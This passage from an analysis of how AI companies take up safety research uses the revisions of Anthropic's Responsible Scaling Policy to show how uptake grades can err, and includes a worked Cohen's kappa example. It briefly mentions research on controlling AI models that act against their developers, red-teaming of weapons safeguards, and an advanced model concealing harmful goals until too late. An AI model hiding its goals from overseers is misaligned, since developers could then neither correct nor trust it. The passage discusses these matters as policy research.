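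| Influence | Did it change a decision, and what would your organisation have decided without it? | Major: the official who reads a paper and the body that decides may be in different organisations |

The cognition question needs plausible wrong answers. For the auditing paper, the wrong answers could be that companies should test their own models more often, that a government laboratory should approve every model, or that companies should publish all their training data. An official who has only heard that the paper is about "checking AI companies" would have trouble picking the right answer.

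The survey leaves out formal adoption and implementation because laws, budgets and enforcement records are better evidence than an official's memory. But it should ask when the official first looked for research on the subject. If the organisation had already made its decision by then, the research probably served to justify that decision.

Changing from frequencies to yes-or-no answers is necessary because an official can't "usually" receive a single paper. But the change means the results aren't comparable with the Canadian ones.

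Small teams are also difficult to survey. The Canadian survey had 833 usable replies, while the Commission's evaluation unit started with 36 people. If all 36 replied, one changed answer would move a result by almost 3 percentage points, and colleagues might recognise each other's answers. A researcher could instead interview the team members and publish the findings without saying who said what.

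## Where the grades go wrong, and how to design against it

A grade for research uptake can be too high, too low or out of date. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, provides examples of all three errors. The company has revised the policy many times since September 2023, keeps the old versions online and has admitted some of its lapses. A company with poorer records would provide fewer examples, but that wouldn't mean analysts had graded it more accurately.

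### Grades that are too high

A policy can cite research more prominently while weakening the commitments related to it. In 2024, RAND, a research organisation, published a report on how to stop thieves from stealing model weights, the files that make up a trained AI model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists the report among eight pieces of security guidance that the company would follow "where appropriate". That version also required protection against theft by governments at its highest threshold for AI research ability. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives RAND more prominence and names its security level 4 as roughly what the most dangerous models would need. But Anthropic now only recommends that level for the whole industry and doesn't promise to reach it alone.

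Anthropic also used RAND's work to explain the change, pointing out in its announcement of version 3.0 that RAND considered the next level up, SL5, "currently not possible" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's staff had evidently read the report and used it in deciding to promise less. An analyst who treated every citation as a sign of compliance would miss this.

Grades can also be too high because a rule covers fewer models than it seems to. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the overall danger from its models, every three to six months. These reports cover all its public models, but they cover an internal model only if it does large-scale research without human help or Anthropic decides it poses significant extra risk. The rule on outside review is narrower still, applying only when a report covers an exceptionally capable model and leaves out important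 information. Grading either practice with a plain "yes" would hide these limits.

Low fidelity is harder to see from outside, but Anthropic has described some of its own. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. A count of lapses would treat these two as equally serious, although the delay probably made no difference and the missing techniques can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that risk to be low.

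Anthropic responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. Under the new rule, a test held three months and three days after the previous one would have complied. Fidelity can therefore improve because a company becomes more careful or because it relaxes the rule, and an analyst needs both versions of the rule to tell which happened.

Finally, an analyst may credit outside researchers with a company's own idea. The post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes the company's 2023 announcement, which thanks ARC Evals (now METR) for originating the framework that "inspired our approach". This is good evidence that the general idea came from outside. But it doesn't show who thought of each rule, so crediting ARC Evals with the whole policy would probably give it credit for some of Anthropic's work.

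Relying on publication dates would have led to the opposite mistake. Anthropic's first policy is dated 19 September 2023, and the METR post it later linked to as the source of the framework is dated 26 September. From those dates alone, the outside idea seems to have come a week after the policy, too late to have influenced it.

### Grades that are too low

Companies may use research without telling anyone. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts of safety work that leading AI companies have kept to themselves. A former OpenAI employee wrote in July 2025 that the company doesn't publish most of its safety work. Google DeepMind reportedly introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Anthropic researchers said they were generally free to publish but weighed the benefits against the effort. Much of this evidence is anecdotal, and it is stronger on whether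 companies withhold work than on why.

How a gap in the public record affects the grade depends on the reason for the gap. An engineer might adapt a published method, get a small improvement and never find time to write it up, or a company might keep a safeguard secret so that attackers can't study it. In both cases the public record understates use. But the essay also suggests that a company might decide a technique costs too much to use, then keep it secret to avoid criticism for not using it. An analyst therefore can't assume that a fuller record would raise the grade, and should leave it at "unknown".

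Counting papers can miss research that companies use but don't publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. None was mainly about controlling AI models that might act against their developers' wishes. The companies may still have done such work, and Delaney and colleagues warn that leaving out unpublished research could be a significant limitation. They tried to compensate by asking which kinds of research would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or improve its products. Those incentives are a sensible guide to where to look for hidden use, but they aren't evidence of it.

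*On closed-door AI safety research* proposes letting outside auditors see a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement. Auditors could verify uptake the same way. They would only have to confirm that the company uses a method, and on which models, without revealing how the method works.

A grade can also be too low because an idea has become too familiar to cite. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed this as a safety technique and that it also makes models more helpful. A company that trains a chatbot this way today has little reason to cite the original research. To find such cases, an analyst has to search descriptions of training for the method rather than for citations.

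Even then, the impact stage is hard to grade. The technique helped make chatbots profitable, and *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that this led to more research on making models powerful. Its overall effect on risk is disputed, and the ladder has no grade for research that everyone implemented but that made the original problem worse.

### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Some grades are correct when given but wrong a year later. Suppose the advice is that a company should pause when its safeguards fall behind its models' abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original wording, under which its safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in such a case. Version 2.2 was more explicit. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause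 training until that security was in place.

Version 3.0 dropped the general pledge. It promises delays in only two situations, both involving models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year:

- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
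- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The table grades the policy before and after the change.

| Stage | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reception and cognition | Yes: Anthropic credits METR's framework | Yes |
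| Reference | Yes: it treats adequate safeguards as a condition for going ahead | Changed: it argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| Effort | Yes: it plans exercises to prepare for a pause | Partly: it promises to argue for industry-wide rules |
| Adoption | Yes, with an escape clause | Partly: delays in two situations |
| Implementation | Unknown: no reported pause under the pledge | Not yet due: no report that either situation has arisen |
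| Impact | Unknown | Unknown |

These grades apply only to the advice about pausing. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. It also added the Risk Reports, so a single grade for the whole policy would combine a withdrawn pledge with a new practice.

Anthropic's main reason was that the overall risk depends on every developer. If it paused alone, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements without help. Anthropic remembered the advice but had changed its mind about following it alone. An analyst can check whether the company acts on its own reasoning. For example, if companies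 need to act together, Anthropic should be pressing hard for regulation, and Williams and Freund think it has done less than that reasoning requires.

The earlier grade may have been too high as well. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, though he accepts that it had been easy to get a different impression. One reader replied in a comment that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". An analyst who relied on those conversations would have recorded a firmer commitment than one who read the footnote.

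The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The decision may have been right, but it shows how a company could appear to follow a rule while deciding for itself whether the rule applied.

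Later events made it even harder to infer Anthropic's practice from its written policy. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still did not commit it to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also delayed early training of its next model by six weeks to improve its safeguards. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

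Anthropic weakened its written pledge in February and slowed down in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delays, Amodei (2026) wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model. The delays are evidence that Anthropic was willing, but they don't restore the requirement. The adoption grade should therefore stay at "partly", with the delays recorded separately under practice.

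Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an analyst who checked once a year could have missed four of them. The company does log its changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened without a clear justification, and noted that outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable revision from a retreat without a change log.

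### Whether deeper uptake makes AI safer

Even correct grades don't show that a higher stage is better. Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but came to prefer honesty about constraints to a pledge Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A lower adoption grade can therefore come with better information about what a company will do, but also with more danger.

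A broader objection is that safety research can backfire if only careful companies use it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* sets out the argument. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) It has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable models improve them faster.
2. Cautious companies develop models more slowly than reckless ones.
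3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong regulation, cautious companies will adopt more safety research than reckless ones.

If all four are true, each new safeguard slows the careful companies and helps the reckless ones pull ahead. The essay therefore ranks strong research with weak regulation below weak research with weak regulation, because the careful companies can at least keep up when the research is weak. It ranks strong research with strong regulation highest, since everyone has to follow the same rules.

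An average grade would hide this problem. Suppose five companies are all at stage 2, and then two careful ones move to stage 6. The average rises from 2 to 3.6, even though the other three have changed nothing and one of them may now take the lead.

Some evidence supports the fourth premise. In the written commitments that Stelling and colleagues scored, only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies got no credit for internal audits. But companies don't fall neatly into careful and reckless groups. Cohere, which had the lowest overall score, was one of only four companies that got any credit for a risk executive.

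The second premise is more doubtful, and the essay calls it perhaps the weakest. Safety checks may become easy enough that they hardly slow anyone down. A careless company may also lose more time to a serious failure than it saved by skipping the checks, although an advanced model with harmful goals might not reveal them until it was too late. Customers and investors may favour safer companies too. The essay expresses doubt about investors, but Anthropic reached a valuation of $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026. That was before it announced its delays, and investors may have had other reasons to buy, but its reputation for caution had evidently not driven them all away.

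Another reply is that careful companies can lead others to follow their example. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Amodei has also described asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then usually take more interest in the practice, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Thezvi likes this effect but worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic is simultaneously encouraging its rivals to race toward more powerful AI, and that its best practices are still far from adequate.

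Companies can copy changes for the worse as well as improvements. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

The argument about uneven uptake doesn't show that safety research does harm, because it depends on how much safeguards slow companies down. But it is a good reason to report each company's grades separately and note which companies have the most capable models. If the least careful company is far behind the others, its poor grades matter less than if it were in the lead.

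### A better record

The rubrics for companies and government agencies already grade each stage separately instead of giving a single score. Besides "yes", "no", "partly", "unknown" and "not yet due", they need a "withdrawn" grade. The old grade should stay visible with its dates. The table shows a possible entry for one stage.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | Pause when safeguards fall behind a model's abilities |
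| Organisation and stage | Anthropic, adoption |
| Grade | Partly; "yes" under version 2.2 |
| Scope | Exceptionally capable models, in two competitive situations |
| Dates | General pledge ended on 24 February 2026; version 3.4 checked |
| Type of evidence | Company policy |
| Source of the idea | METR's framework, which Anthropic acknowledges |
| Confidence | High for the wording, low for how Anthropic would judge a "significant lead" |
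| Check again | When Anthropic changes the policy, or after three months |

The scope field would stop an analyst from applying a rule for public models to internal ones. The type of evidence shows whether a grade rests on a promise, a company's account of its own practice or an outsider's inspection. An analyst should give a reason for each confidence rating, because a policy can state clearly what a company promises without showing whether the company keeps the promise.

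Anthropic already keeps a similar record of its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives a goal dated 19 February 2026 and due by 1 January 2027. The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of outsiders who do this for rewards. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October and removed it from the current list on 19 October. The dates make the claim easy to follow, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, so the entry should list the type of evidence as a company's own account.

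### Two raters and their agreement

Two people should grade the same documents, and neither should see the other's grades until both have finished. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, is a partial precedent because it labels its summary as awaiting review by a second editor. Review catches mistakes, but a reviewer who has seen the first answer may be inclined to agree with it.

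They can then calculate Cohen's kappa to allow for agreement by chance, as in the tests of the SEER survey. Suppose two raters judge whether a company has adopted each of 40 pieces of advice, answering "yes" or "unknown" each time.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Rater A: unknown | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

They agree on 30 of the 40, or 75 per cent. But some of that agreement would happen even if their answers were unrelated. Rater A says "yes" 60 per cent of the time and rater B 65 per cent, so both would say "yes" by chance in 0.60 × 0.65, or 39 per cent of cases. Both would say "unknown" in 0.40 × 0.35, or 14 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 53 per cent, and

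kappa = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.47

The raters achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is a kappa below the usual minimum of 0.60. They should find out which definitions they read differently, rewrite those definitions and grade a new set of documents. They should still publish the first kappa, because agreement reached after a discussion isn't independent.

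As with SEER, kappa can be very low when most answers are the same. At the impact stage, each rater might answer "unknown" for 34 of 40 cases. If both answer "unknown" on the same 29 cases and "yes" on the same one, they again agree on 75 per cent. But chance agreement is now 74.5 per cent, so kappa falls to 0.02. A report should therefore give the full table for each stage along with kappa, since neither percentage agreement nor kappa is enough by itself.

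With more than two grades, ordinary kappa also counts a disagreement between "yes" and "partly" as heavily as one between "yes" and "no". Weighted kappa can give less weight to disagreements between neighbouring grades, but "unknown" has no natural place between "yes" and "no", so the raters would have to analyse it separately.

### Writing to suit the rubric

Two careful raters can agree completely and both be wrong if a company's documents are misleading. Once grades affect a company's reputation, its staff have a reason to write documents that score well. They could summarise a paper correctly to earn a grade for cognition, or adopt a rule the company already follows. Anthropic acknowledged this temptation when it explained version 3.0 of its policy. It wrote that it could have defined its higher safety levels in ways that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's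 purpose.

Changing how "unknown" is graded wouldn't remove the problem. If an "unknown" carries no penalty, a company can protect itself by publishing less, but if it counts against the company, staff may produce more documents without changing anything else. Outsiders can also tell when a company breaks a specific promise, so a strict rubric could encourage vaguer ones.

Outside inspections would help, especially if the inspectors chose which models and records to examine, because staff would find it harder to prepare only the documents they expected to show. But inspectors need the company's permission or a legal right of access, and even with complete records they may not be able to tell what the company would have done without the research.
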